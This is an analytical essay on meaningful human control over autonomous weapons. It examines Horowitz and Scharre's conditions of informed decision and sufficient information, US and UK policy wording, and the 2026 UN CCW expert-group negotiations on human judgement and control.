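According to Bode and Watts, this reduced role then became a norm without any government openly stating it. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and each one that adopts automated features makes the arrangement look more normal. An article for E-International Relations similarly argued that the main issue with autonomous weapons in general is the gradual acceptance of practices that compromise human control, more than the novelty of autonomy. If this is right, Horowitz and Scharre's inference is partly circular, because they take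 the standard for adequate control from existing practice, which has itself lowered people's idea of what is adequate.

The history of bombing gives the same objection some support. Scharre and Horowitz noted that combatants carpet-bombed whole cities before they had precision-guided weapons, and that some human rights groups now suggest dropping unguided bombs on an urban area could be a war crime. They used this history to show that automation can increase human control, which is a fair point. But it also shows that a practice armed forces consider normal can become very hard for them to defend a generation later.

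Horowitz and Scharre can reasonably reply that five failures in more than thirty years are too few to show that operators generally lack control, especially without knowing how often these systems fired correctly. The failures may also have resulted from particular systems' poor designs or badly prepared crews, which the third component of their definition already covers. They never claimed that every use of an accepted weapon is well controlled.

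The standard that Bode and Watts proposed is also fairly close to Horowitz and Scharre's. It requires operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions and to understand the situation sufficiently. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it too much, and to abort the use of force. Apart from the abort option, Horowitz and Scharre could accept most of this. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether the crews of existing air defences meet such a standard, and the number of countries that own the systems doesn't help to settle that.

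The month after it published the working paper, CNAS made a more modest claim in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). The statement presented the three components as a description of how people control weapons today. It left open whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary and whether governments should adopt it. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a description of present practice can help governments see what autonomy might change without implying that present practice is good enough.

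People may also accept a weapon for reasons that have little to do with human control. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argued that control is sometimes impossible or an illusion, and that a human in the loop can make a system work less well. One of its examples was a ship's self-defence system that responds at superhuman speed. On this view, a navy may be right to use the system but wrong to say it is under meaningful human control.

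Horowitz and Scharre would reply that people control the system through its rules, the decision to activate it and the ability to turn it off. These are real forms of control over the system, but they don't give anyone a choice about an individual shot. Navies' acceptance of the system doesn't show which kind of control is necessary, because it is consistent with both views.

### Were the weapons uncontroversial?

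Scharre exaggerated when he wrote that no one objected to existing weapons. Two months earlier, Article 36 had asked governments to explain how they controlled their "automatic" and "semi-autonomous" weapons. It doubted claims that governments were fully implementing existing law, because they had published so little about possible civilian matches for these weapons' targets. According to the Arms Control Association, Laura Boillot of Article 36 told a meeting of CCW members in November 2014 that the autonomous features of existing weapons needed further study. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledged that some activists had raised concerns about the next generation of precision-guided weapons.

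Still, asking for information about a weapon is different from asking armed forces to give it up. ICRAC was prepared to accept missile defences, and Article 36 did not call for a ban on them. Article 36 recommended much the same method as Horowitz and Scharre, describing the controls on existing weapons as "critical guidance" for judging new ones. But it feared that armed forces would gradually let weapons search wider areas for longer as sensors improve. It therefore wanted tight limits on the area and duration of an attack, while Horowitz and Scharre wanted the definition to leave room for variation.

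Antipersonnel mines are a more serious problem for the claim that governments will not give up weapons they already use. In an AFP interview reported in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, cited mines and warship missile defences as autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. Armies around the world once laid antipersonnel mines routinely, but most states have since joined a treaty that bans them.

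Scharre and Horowitz mostly left mines out of their discussion because mines are simple and predictable, and people usually know where they have put them. A better reply is that the mine ban followed years of public controversy over civilian victims, while Horowitz and Scharre's prediction covered only uncontroversial weapons. This defends the prediction but makes it less useful, because a weapon can become controversial once people learn more about what it does. If the failures that Bode and Watts examined had caused as much public anger as mines did, governments might have accepted stricter rules on air defence.

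### Missile defence and weapons that hunt people

Only one of the seven cases in the table is about autonomous weapons. In the other six a person picks the target, so they show that human control varies but provide little evidence about what happens when a machine picks it. The CNAS statement described its findings as being about "weapons that are not autonomous". Most of the evidence about autonomy therefore comes from supervised defences, which are an unusually easy case.

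Scharre and Horowitz wrote that armed forces had used supervised defensive systems very narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and that the systems fire at objects rather than people. The only possible exception they found was a South Korean sentry robot, and their sources disagreed about whether it could fire without a person's authorisation. A weapon's risks differ depending on whether it can move around and whether it targets people or missiles. After an expert meeting in 2014, the ICRC thought existing systems might show what level of human control is appropriate, but it similarly noted that they tended to have limited tasks and predictable surroundings.

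In the same interview, as Head Topics reported it, Gisel explained why missile defence is a poor guide to other weapons. On the high seas, an incoming missile has a recognisable signature and the risks are relatively limited. A loitering munition that searches for radars might find one on infrastructure that civilians also use. A weapon that targets combatants raises a further problem because a soldier, unlike a missile, may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. The law then protects that soldier, but the weapon may not detect the change.

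Horowitz and Scharre's definition would apply the same questions to automated naval guns and to weapons that armies release to hunt people, but the answers could be opposite, so allowing the guns would not justify the other weapons. A ship's officer can know before activating the defences that almost anything flying fast towards the ship will be a weapon. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon over a town for a day cannot know who will be there in the afternoon, or which soldiers will have surrendered. That person does not have enough information to ensure that the attacks are lawful, so a flexible definition can still be strict about this weapon.

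This is a good reply to the worry about surrender, but it doesn't answer all of Gisel's objections. He also said that weapons that target people reduce them to data, and that a machine process then decides who lives and who dies. That objection would remain even if a commander knew that everyone in an area was an enemy soldier who would not surrender, because it concerns how the weapon kills. So the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as rules to ensure human control over the use of force.

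## The two conditions: an informed, conscious decision and enough information to judge lawfulness

Horowitz and Scharre compared these engagements and identified two conditions that the people in them have in common. First, they make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons". Second, their knowledge of the target, the weapon and the circumstances gives them "sufficient information to ensure the lawfulness of the action they are taking".

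### What the wording requires

A decision can be conscious without being informed. A soldier who fires into a dark building out of anger knows that he is using force, but not who is inside. An operator can also have every relevant fact on the screen and still hardly be making a decision, if he approves the fortieth alert of the night out of habit.

Horowitz and Scharre did not define "informed" or "conscious". They explained the decision condition mainly by an example of what it excludes, a person who pushes a button when a light blinks. A person in control combines the sensor data with other knowledge "to make a judgment about whether a given engagement is lawful and appropriate". "Conscious" therefore seems to mean that the person judges instead of reacting by reflex. The judgment can be quick, since they counted a soldier's split-second choice as meeting the condition. An essay in the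 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) proposed replacing "meaningful" with "mindful", to describe control based on deliberate, conscious judgment. Deliberate judgment is probably a stricter requirement than Horowitz and Scharre's.

A decision can be correct without being informed. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, used the theory of knowledge to ask when a combatant's belief about a person is justified. In one example, a combatant believes someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, is helping them. The belief is true, but the evidence doesn't support it, because the charity also treats fighters. Devitt argued that protecting civilians should not depend on this kind of luck.

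In the information condition, "sufficient" ties the amount of information to a purpose. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's "adequate" to ICRAC's "full", and explained that a person needs enough to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. This takes knowledge of three things:

- **The target:** what it is, and whether the law permits an attack on it.
- **The weapon:** how it will behave, what it will damage and where its limits are.
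- **The context:** who and what else is nearby, and what the attack is supposed to achieve.

Missing one piece of information can make the rest useless. An officer who knows that a building is a headquarters and how far the bomb's blast will reach still cannot judge proportionality without knowing whether people live next door.

Context is probably the weakest of the three in practice. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described to the podcaster Schneider a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires a missile that will find it with its own seeker. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Horowitz described this as the status quo since the 1980s. The pilot may know the target and the weapon well, but meets the information condition only if something else, such as earlier intelligence or a restriction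 on where to fire, addresses the risk of hitting a school or hospital. So using an accepted weapon doesn't always meet the condition.

"Ensure" is too strong if it means a guarantee. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) described a decision he made as an Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If several reports that all agreed did not give him enough information, few commanders in battle ever have enough. Elsewhere in their paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that people must be able to "assess" lawfulness, which is closer to what people can do.

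The condition refers to what people know, but their information must be "sufficient". A commander who knows too little to judge whether an attack is lawful therefore has to find out more or hold fire. Knowing nothing about the neighbouring flats does not allow a commander to ignore them.

### Controllability

A well-informed person can decide carefully and still start an attack that goes wrong because the weapon does something nobody intended. Horowitz and Scharre therefore added a third component, which requires that the weapon be designed and tested, and its operators trained, to "ensure effective control over the use of the weapon".

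They thought armed forces generally have no interest in weapons they cannot control, but might accept more risk if they feared falling behind a rival. Any weapon can fail, but a failing autonomous weapon could in theory go on to select and attack many wrong targets. Such a weapon might be legal when it works properly and still be too dangerous to use.

Horowitz and Scharre based the content of this component on two earlier lists. UNIDIR listed the system's predictability, the operator's understanding of it, its mobility, and limits on where and for how long it operates. The US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapons required, among other things, safeties in hardware and software, protection against tampering, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and tests against opponents who adapt.

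Controllability also supports the information condition, because operators can know how a weapon will behave only if someone has tested it in similar circumstances. In its statement to diplomats a month later, CNAS added that the testing should take place in "a realistic operating environment".

The component does not require a way to call the weapon back. Horowitz and Scharre held that trained operators effectively control even a fire-and-forget missile because they understand how it works in a given environment. Devitt made a similar point about archers, who cannot stop an arrow after releasing it. An expert still controls the shot by sensing the wind and waiting for a lull. A novice may want to hit the target just as much but lacks the skill to control where the arrow goes.

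Other writers have given design and preparation a larger role. The Modern War Institute's essay *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* recommended tracing human judgment throughout a weapon's life cycle. The American research organisation CNA analysed recent operations and concluded that focusing narrowly on the moment of pulling the trigger would not protect civilians adequately. It proposed a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing, and wanted to focus more on reducing mistaken attacks than on processes such as human control.

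CNA is right that a careful decision at the last moment can't make up for a bad weapon or a bad target list. But testing can't establish in advance whether the harm to a particular street will be excessive, so controllability can't replace the other two conditions.

### Who is responsible

Horowitz and Scharre wanted any definition to address the worries that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes and that people would hand moral responsibility for killing to machines. They cited the two friendly aircraft that the Patriot system shot down in 2003 as a real example of the accountability problem. They reason that a person who consciously decides to use a weapon, and who knows enough to tell whether the attack is lawful, is responsible for the attack, can be held to account for it, and can't blame the machine.

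Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explained why a government cannot achieve the same result just by naming a responsible officer. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked these could be unfair, and courts might find it difficult to convict them. Horowitz and Scharre's account covers most of this list, since an informed person has the knowledge, a conscious decision involves intention, and training provides much of the capacity. Opportunity is less clear, because an operator might understand everything about an attack and still have no real option to refuse it. The word "decision" presumably excludes that case, but Horowitz and Scharre did not discuss it.

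A person can also be responsible without having been in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is to blame if it kills the wrong people, but this doesn't show that the commander had enough information to use it lawfully. An army that can name an accountable officer for every attack may therefore still fail to meet the information condition.

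An attack often involves several people. Horowitz and Scharre held that if one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is responsible for their own part. Nobody in the chain needs complete information, and people may rely on decisions that others have made. But they added that this "does not mean blind trust or abrogating moral judgment".

They did not explain how to tell reasonable reliance from blind trust. Ramos relied heavily on others, but he had reason to, because he knew the people reporting to him and their reports fitted the intercepts. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His trust would have been blind if he had ignored signs of a mistake or had no idea how his men had reached their conclusions. On this reading, people who rely on others need to know roughly what the others have checked, have grounds to think them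 competent, and be ready to stop if something doesn't fit.

### Four cases

A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on meets neither condition, because they have no judgment to make and no information to base one on.

The case becomes harder if an officer tells the person that the light means "enemy missile approaching, no friendly aircraft nearby", and explains how the sensors determine this and when they fail. The person makes the same hand movement, but now knows something about the attack and can notice when an alert looks wrong. Both conditions depend on what the person understands, so an observer watching only the hand couldn't tell whether either is met.

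A pilot who fires beyond visual range knows about the target only through machines. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions allow this because they don't restrict where information comes from. The pilot still has to interpret the radar data and identification signals, know what the missile's seeker might lock on to, and know whether airliners use that part of the sky. A pilot who fires at whatever the display marks as hostile, without considering any of this, is close to the button presser.

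Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagined a successor to today's missiles that would use image recognition to look for its target where no communications link works. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz thought the only difference from existing missiles was a smarter seeker. That view is plausible if the operator knows that only enemy aircraft are in the search area. If other aircraft might be there, the operator also needs to know how well the seeker tells them apart, and that information has to come from testing.

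A crew that bombs a pre-planned target did not choose it and may never have seen the intelligence, so they do not know enough to judge the whole attack for themselves. Horowitz and Scharre require only that they know enough about their own action, which is to release this bomb at this place. They can rely on the planners for the rest.

The ban on blind trust matters most when the crew arrives. If they find a wedding party in the courtyard, they can no longer rely on the earlier approval, because they know something the planners did not. They would then have to refrain from attacking, or at least report back before continuing.

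Horowitz used the Phalanx as an example, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. He saw human judgment in both the command decision to use the system to protect the ship and the operator's decision to change the mode.

The officer can meet both conditions for the change of mode, but only by knowing what makes the gun fire, what is flying nearby and whether the ship's own helicopter is on its way back. This result depends on treating the change of mode, rather than each shot, as the relevant action.

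### What control adds to the law

Horowitz and Scharre described two views of how meaningful human control relates to existing law. According to the more modest view, meaningful human control adds no new duty. It is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can follow existing rules, which are the same whether someone strikes a blow directly, fires from an unmanned aircraft or releases an autonomous weapon.

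The other view, which they called maximalist, treats meaningful human control as a separate requirement with the same standing as distinction and proportionality. A weapon that complied with every existing rule would still be illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it. Some supporters, including Asaro, think the law has always implied such a requirement, but nobody had to spell it out while people used force directly.

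Using an imaginary machine that never breaks the laws of war would be lawful on the modest view but might be unlawful on the maximalist one. Amoroso and Tamburrini explained why. They assigned three functions to human control: to act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law, to make accountability possible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The perfect machine would make the fail-safe unnecessary, but it still would not be a moral agent.

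The law may be less neutral than this contrast suggests. A contributor to an ICRC blog (2018) asked whether the law of armed conflict entitles victims to the best protection possible or the best protection humanly possible. Current standards often refer to a human commander making a specific legal determination. If the reference to a human is essential, a person has to decide even where a machine would decide better, and existing law already contains much of what the maximalists want.

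Horowitz and Scharre took neither side. They argued that a definition should address accountability, moral responsibility and controllability whichever view one holds. But their conditions suit the modest view better, because they require only enough information to ensure lawfulness. Suppose a commander knew from exhaustive testing that a machine would never attack unlawfully. The commander would seem to have enough information to use it lawfully, while knowing very little about the people it would kill. A maximalist would object that no human had judged whether those people should die.

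The international talks have kept the two aims separate. Work (2021), a former American deputy defence secretary, said the discussions were about how much human involvement is needed to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns.

### How the authors have revised the account

In *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, a short version of the paper published by Just Security, the two authors called the conditions "merely a starting point". Both have since restated the conditions in different ways, and neither seems to have withdrawn them.

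Scharre made the larger change in CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), which he adapted from his book *Army of None* and which also appeared on a blog of the ICRC. He argued that the law imposes its duties on people, so the person who launches a weapon or orders its launch cannot delegate the duty to ensure that the attack is lawful. He derived three minimum requirements from this:

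1. A person judges whether the attack is lawful.
2. That person has sufficient information about the targets, the weapon, the environment and the context to judge that particular attack.
3. The weapon's autonomy has limits in space, time, possible targets and means of attack.

The new wording requires people to know enough about the attack, rather than about their own action as in the 2015 wording. It also requires a person to make the legal judgment, so the commander of the perfect machine may leave specific targeting functions to it but not the judgment about the attack. The limits are new too. Scharre reasoned that a judgment might stop being valid after enough time had passed or circumstances had changed. Testing and training are no longer on the list. He left open how much information people need and how tight the limits should be.

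Horowitz has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". By 2025 he had worked in the Pentagon, where his office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. He defended the American government's opposition to the phrase, arguing that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. He instead supported "appropriate" human judgment, which he explained as an informed human decision, made before force is used, that ensures accountability and compliance with law. This is very close to the 2015 account.

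Horowitz's emphasis has changed, however, and he now seems much closer to the modest view than the 2015 paper was. In one of his examples, a commander sends autonomous aircraft to attack enemy bombers after rigorous tests have shown that the aircraft identify bombers accurately. Horowitz wrote that the commander would be accountable for the use of force, but he did not say what the commander would need to know about the airspace. In the interview with Schneider, he also found the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons unpersuasive if a weapon hits its targets better than a tired young soldier and a human remains responsible for it.

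### Does the information condition only repeat the law?

A critic could say that the information condition is circular. It requires people to have enough information to comply with the law, but they already need that information to carry out their existing legal duties in an attack. Horowitz and Scharre raised the underlying question themselves when they asked what governments gain by adding meaningful human control to the existing rules.

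One reply is that the condition is useful before there is a specific attack to which the duties of distinction and proportionality can apply. An engineer designing a display cannot weigh the civilian harm from an attack that may happen in ten years, but can ask whether the display will give an operator enough information to weigh it. On the modest view of control, this early check is the purpose of requiring meaningful human control.

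The condition requires that people be able to judge whether an attack is lawful, and separate rules govern how they must act. A commander with excellent information can therefore meet the condition and still deliberately commit a war crime, while even the button presser might hit only lawful targets by luck without meeting it.

Another answer, from Scharre's restatement, is that the law implies the condition without stating it. He quoted the ICRC and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which agree that the rules bind people, not weapons. The manual also states that the law does not require weapons to make legal determinations, even if they can make factual ones such as whether to select and engage a target. Governments that accept this can still disagree about how much a person must know before leaving factual determinations to a machine, so the requirement is worth writing down.

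The standard for how much information is sufficient is still circular. It requires enough information to judge lawfulness, which depends on what the law demands. Scharre accepted that his principle would not tell governments which weapons they may use. He compared it to the rules on proportionality and unnecessary suffering, which are also open to interpretation and still have value. The comparison is fair, but those rules acquired some of their content from long practice, and there has been very little practice with autonomous weapons that attack anything other than missiles, radars and ships.

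### When nobody knows enough about the whole attack

Because the 2015 condition refers to the action each person is taking, a team might satisfy it while nobody understands the attack as a whole. Suppose planners approve a strike on an ammunition depot beside a school, assuming it will happen at night. Another officer moves it to ten in the morning because of an aircraft shortage. The crew checks the coordinates, sees the depot and drops the bomb. The planners had enough information to approve a night strike, the officer to change a timetable, and the crew to hit the right building. The bomb falls while children are in the school because nobody combined what the planners, the officer and the crew each knew.

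Software can add another step to such a chain. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn separated the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. If software recommends targets during the targeting process, an operator may be relying on an officer who relied on the software, and may know little about the evidence behind the target.

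The ban on blind trust helps somewhat here. The officer who changed the time should have asked whether it mattered, and the crew might have wondered about the school. But people often don't know what to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That would help an investigation after the strike, but it would not by itself have brought the facts together beforehand.

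Scharre's 2018 version is better because it requires sufficient information about the particular attack. If one person has to judge the strike on the depot as a whole, that person needs to know both that there is a school and that the time has changed. The 2015 paper already contained part of this solution because it required a "clearly identifiable person who makes the decision to deploy lethal force". If the two were combined, this person could not simply collect other people's approvals. That rule is stricter than the original wording, and the conditions seem to need it to protect anyone in an attack shared among many people.

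### No minimum time

ICRAC demanded sufficient time for deliberation, but Horowitz and Scharre don't mention time in either of their conditions. A military could therefore give its operators two seconds per target and claim that each decision was informed and conscious.

A fixed minimum time would cause problems of its own. A soldier entering a room could not wait ten seconds, and a commander planning to bomb a town would need far longer. People can also do some of the thinking in advance, when they write rules of engagement, train for likely situations or decide whether to switch a system on. Horowitz and Scharre could add that the conditions already implicitly require enough time, because someone who has no time to take in the information on the screen does not make an informed decision, even if all of it is correct.

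But an implicit limit is hard to enforce. The conditions give no way to test whether two seconds are enough for a given operator and display, and an armed force under pressure has a reason to say that they are. Scharre's later time limits do not help, because they restrict how long a weapon may operate after the decision, not how quickly someone may make it. In March 2026, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, he was still asking how people will keep control of warfare at machine speed.

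## Flexible wording in state policy and United Nations texts, and proposals to limit it

The American government adopted flexible wording in November 2012, more than two years before Horowitz and Scharre published theirs. Britain followed with a similar phrase in 2022, and the members of the CCW have since tried to agree on common wording. Each time, officials had to choose how much to specify about what a person must know and decide, and how much to leave to the armed force using the weapon.

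### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department rewrote the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. Because the requirement is about design, a weapon meets it if people could exercise appropriate judgment over its use. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

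The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, American diplomats called it a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between types of warfare, and even between the functions of one weapon, since computers perform some functions better than people do. Their example was a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. They considered the main question to be whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

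Horowitz and Scharre reasoned in much the same way, but the aircraft example shows only that less human control is sometimes better. It doesn't show that this is true of choosing targets, because a computer that pulls a pilot out of a dive doesn't have to judge whether anyone may lawfully be killed.

The rest of the directive is more specific than its best-known phrase. The 2012 version required an interface that lets operators make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets", which is close to Horowitz and Scharre's first condition. The interface had to be easy for trained operators to understand and had to show them the system's status. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before forces field them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they fire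 only at objects.

So the American formula does set limits, at least while the rest of the directive is in force. But American officials decide what is appropriate in each case, they can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and no other government has a say. They can also change the policy. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of Washington Post reporting.

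### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

In 2013 a British minister promised that weapons would always be under human control. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence's policy on military artificial intelligence, used a weaker term, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, a person might supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting the limits within which it operates.

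The second option accommodates a ship's missile defence, which a crew controls mostly through its settings. It could also accommodate a weapon that searches a town for a day within boundaries somebody typed in that morning. Existing law might forbid that attack, but the phrase does not explain why. Even a person who presses a button when a light comes on is involved. "Context-appropriate" adds that the right amount of involvement depends on the circumstances, but does not specify which circumstances call for more.

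British diplomats gave a fuller account in Geneva in September 2026, at the GGE's last session. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, the British delegate argues that the law addresses a human agent, who judges the expected effects of an attack, and that armed forces then put that judgment into effect through measures of control, only some of which are direct human control. This account is much closer to Horowitz and Scharre than "involvement" is, because it starts with a person who makes a legal judgment.

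### The argument over word order

By December 2025 the GGE's working draft had combined the various national terms into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments still struggled to agree on the draft, even though it was not a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said in March that the difficulty of reaching consensus on even non-binding elements showed how hard progress was (Al-Monitor, 2026).

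The draft that he circulated in July had a paragraph on human judgement and control with several practical components. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, listed them:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations
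- limits on the scale of the operation, the type of target, the time, the space and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The ICRC urged governments to keep this level of detail. It regretted that the July draft had dropped the December draft's rule restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

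During the session, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, taken as a single concept, strongly suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Norway objected that moving "human" away from "control" put less emphasis on people directing and limiting the weapon. Pakistan thought the new order could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that people draw the boundaries of the search area, set the target description and can still switch the weapon off.

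A more important disagreement was over the next sentence of the chair's proposal, which delegations on both sides criticized. It said that human beings could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with the law.

Israel feared that the wording would require a human determination for each use. It argued that existing law has no such requirement, and that the text should require a lawful outcome without prescribing how to reach it. Its alternative would have allowed direct or indirect control as long as the weapon's use complied with the law. This would remove the decision condition, because an attack could meet Israel's standard even if no one had judged whether it was lawful.

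Norway and Pakistan thought the sentence required too little. Norway read it as suggesting that a judgment before activation is always enough, although the duty to take constant care may require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan warned that a state might decide in good faith that a weapon will behave lawfully, and so satisfy the paragraph, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. The Pakistani delegate distinguished taking care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

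Both countries preferred wording based on an Irish proposal, under which people must make the necessary judgments and remain able to give effect to them throughout the operation. Singapore responded that in air defence, threats arrive in seconds and a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully in that time. It added that a duty to keep control throughout seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

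Norway's reply seems right, and it covers Singapore's case. An officer who has switched on a ship's defences does not have to approve each shot, but must be able to hold fire if an airliner approaches. This reading does not require a minimum time or a person in every loop, but is stricter than requiring only a single judgment before launch.

### Whether the safeguards were compulsory

Governments also disagreed about the practical measures. Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate", these measures, which it regarded as examples of useful tools. Canada did not think they were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" already risked turning essential safeguards into options.

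According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate answered that the measures were already general. They set no maximum area or duration for an attack, reflected what armed forces do with existing weapons, and in several cases required only that a user *can* do something. The delegate said that making them optional as well would make them meaningless. The ICRC considered all of the measures necessary for every autonomous weapon, even though the details vary.

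This distinction matters for Horowitz and Scharre's argument. The variety of engagements is a reason not to fix the same time limit for a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but it does not excuse the users of either weapon from setting a limit. A firm duty to have a safeguard is therefore compatible with flexibility about its content, and the states that wanted an optional list needed another argument for it.

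The chair dropped the reference to the number of engagements from the new version, on the ground that "scale of operation" covered it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria and Norway wanted it back. Norway said that making a weapon stop after a set number of attacks, until someone authorises more, is a practical way to keep it within what its commander intended.

### What governments removed on the last night

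On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The transcript of that morning, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against any further dilution. South Korea, France and Canada said they could accept it as it stood. The United States also praised its balance but wanted further work, which its delegate described as a technical exercise, on how the text stated the law.

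American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, behind closed doors and with the cameras off, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. The GGE stopped the clock on Friday evening to finish, so the report is dated 4 September, although delegates adopted it early on the 5th.

Human Rights Watch said that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, to ethical considerations, or to the design and development of the weapons. Austria, which joined the consensus, told a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

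The American position on two of these words, "traceable" and "reliable", seems inconsistent with the country's own policy. Since 2023, Directive 3000.09 has required artificial intelligence in autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include being traceable and reliable. The United States may have accepted these standards as national policy while refusing to let an international text present them as law. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, noted that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment in particular.

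The Post also reported that the two delegations removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. If so, that cut mattered most for the decision condition. But Docherty's list from the start of the week contains no duty to review every target, and Human Rights Watch did not mention such a cut afterwards. The newspaper may have been describing the disputed sentence about a human determination, or the clause that let a human assess legal compliance.

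It is similarly unclear which law the text refers to. Human Rights Watch said the final version narrowed this to international humanitarian law. In den Bosch described it as international law applicable in armed conflict, which resembles an American proposal. Norway had thought this would still include human rights law to the extent it applies in war.

### How much of the two conditions survives

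In den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week. In his summary, control and human judgment are required to ensure compliance with the law, and the report specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. It also requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

The text keeps a weak form of the decision condition. It requires some human judgment in the use of an autonomous weapon, so a state that left everything to machines, including the legal assessment, would depart from it. But neither In den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch described any requirement that the judgment be informed or concern a particular attack. According to the United Nations transcript of the last evening, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the words about control and human judgment create no new legal standard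 and do not require constant direct human control at every phase.

Part of the information condition also survives in the requirement about understanding a weapon's effects. When the chair presented his Thursday draft, he explained that a small change to this passage would ensure only that a weapon can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that anyone does understand it. Horowitz and Scharre set a stricter condition, which concerns what the people involved in an attack actually know. A weapon could meet the chair's wording if an engineer understands it, even if the lieutenant who launches it does not.

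The loss of predictability and reliability weakens controllability most. The adopted report still contains measures to reduce risks over the life of a weapon, and a requirement to understand a weapon's effects would be hard to meet if the weapon were unpredictable. A government that wanted to apply Horowitz and Scharre's standard could therefore find support for it in the report, but the report would not oblige an unwilling government to apply it.

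The agreed description of the weapons also affects the argument for flexibility. The text covers a system that can select and engage targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before its adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is still covered. In most of the engagements that Horowitz and Scharre compared, a person picks the target, so these seem to fall outside the text. Rules limited to the weapons it covers could therefore be stricter without prohibiting the ordinary missiles that pilots fire.

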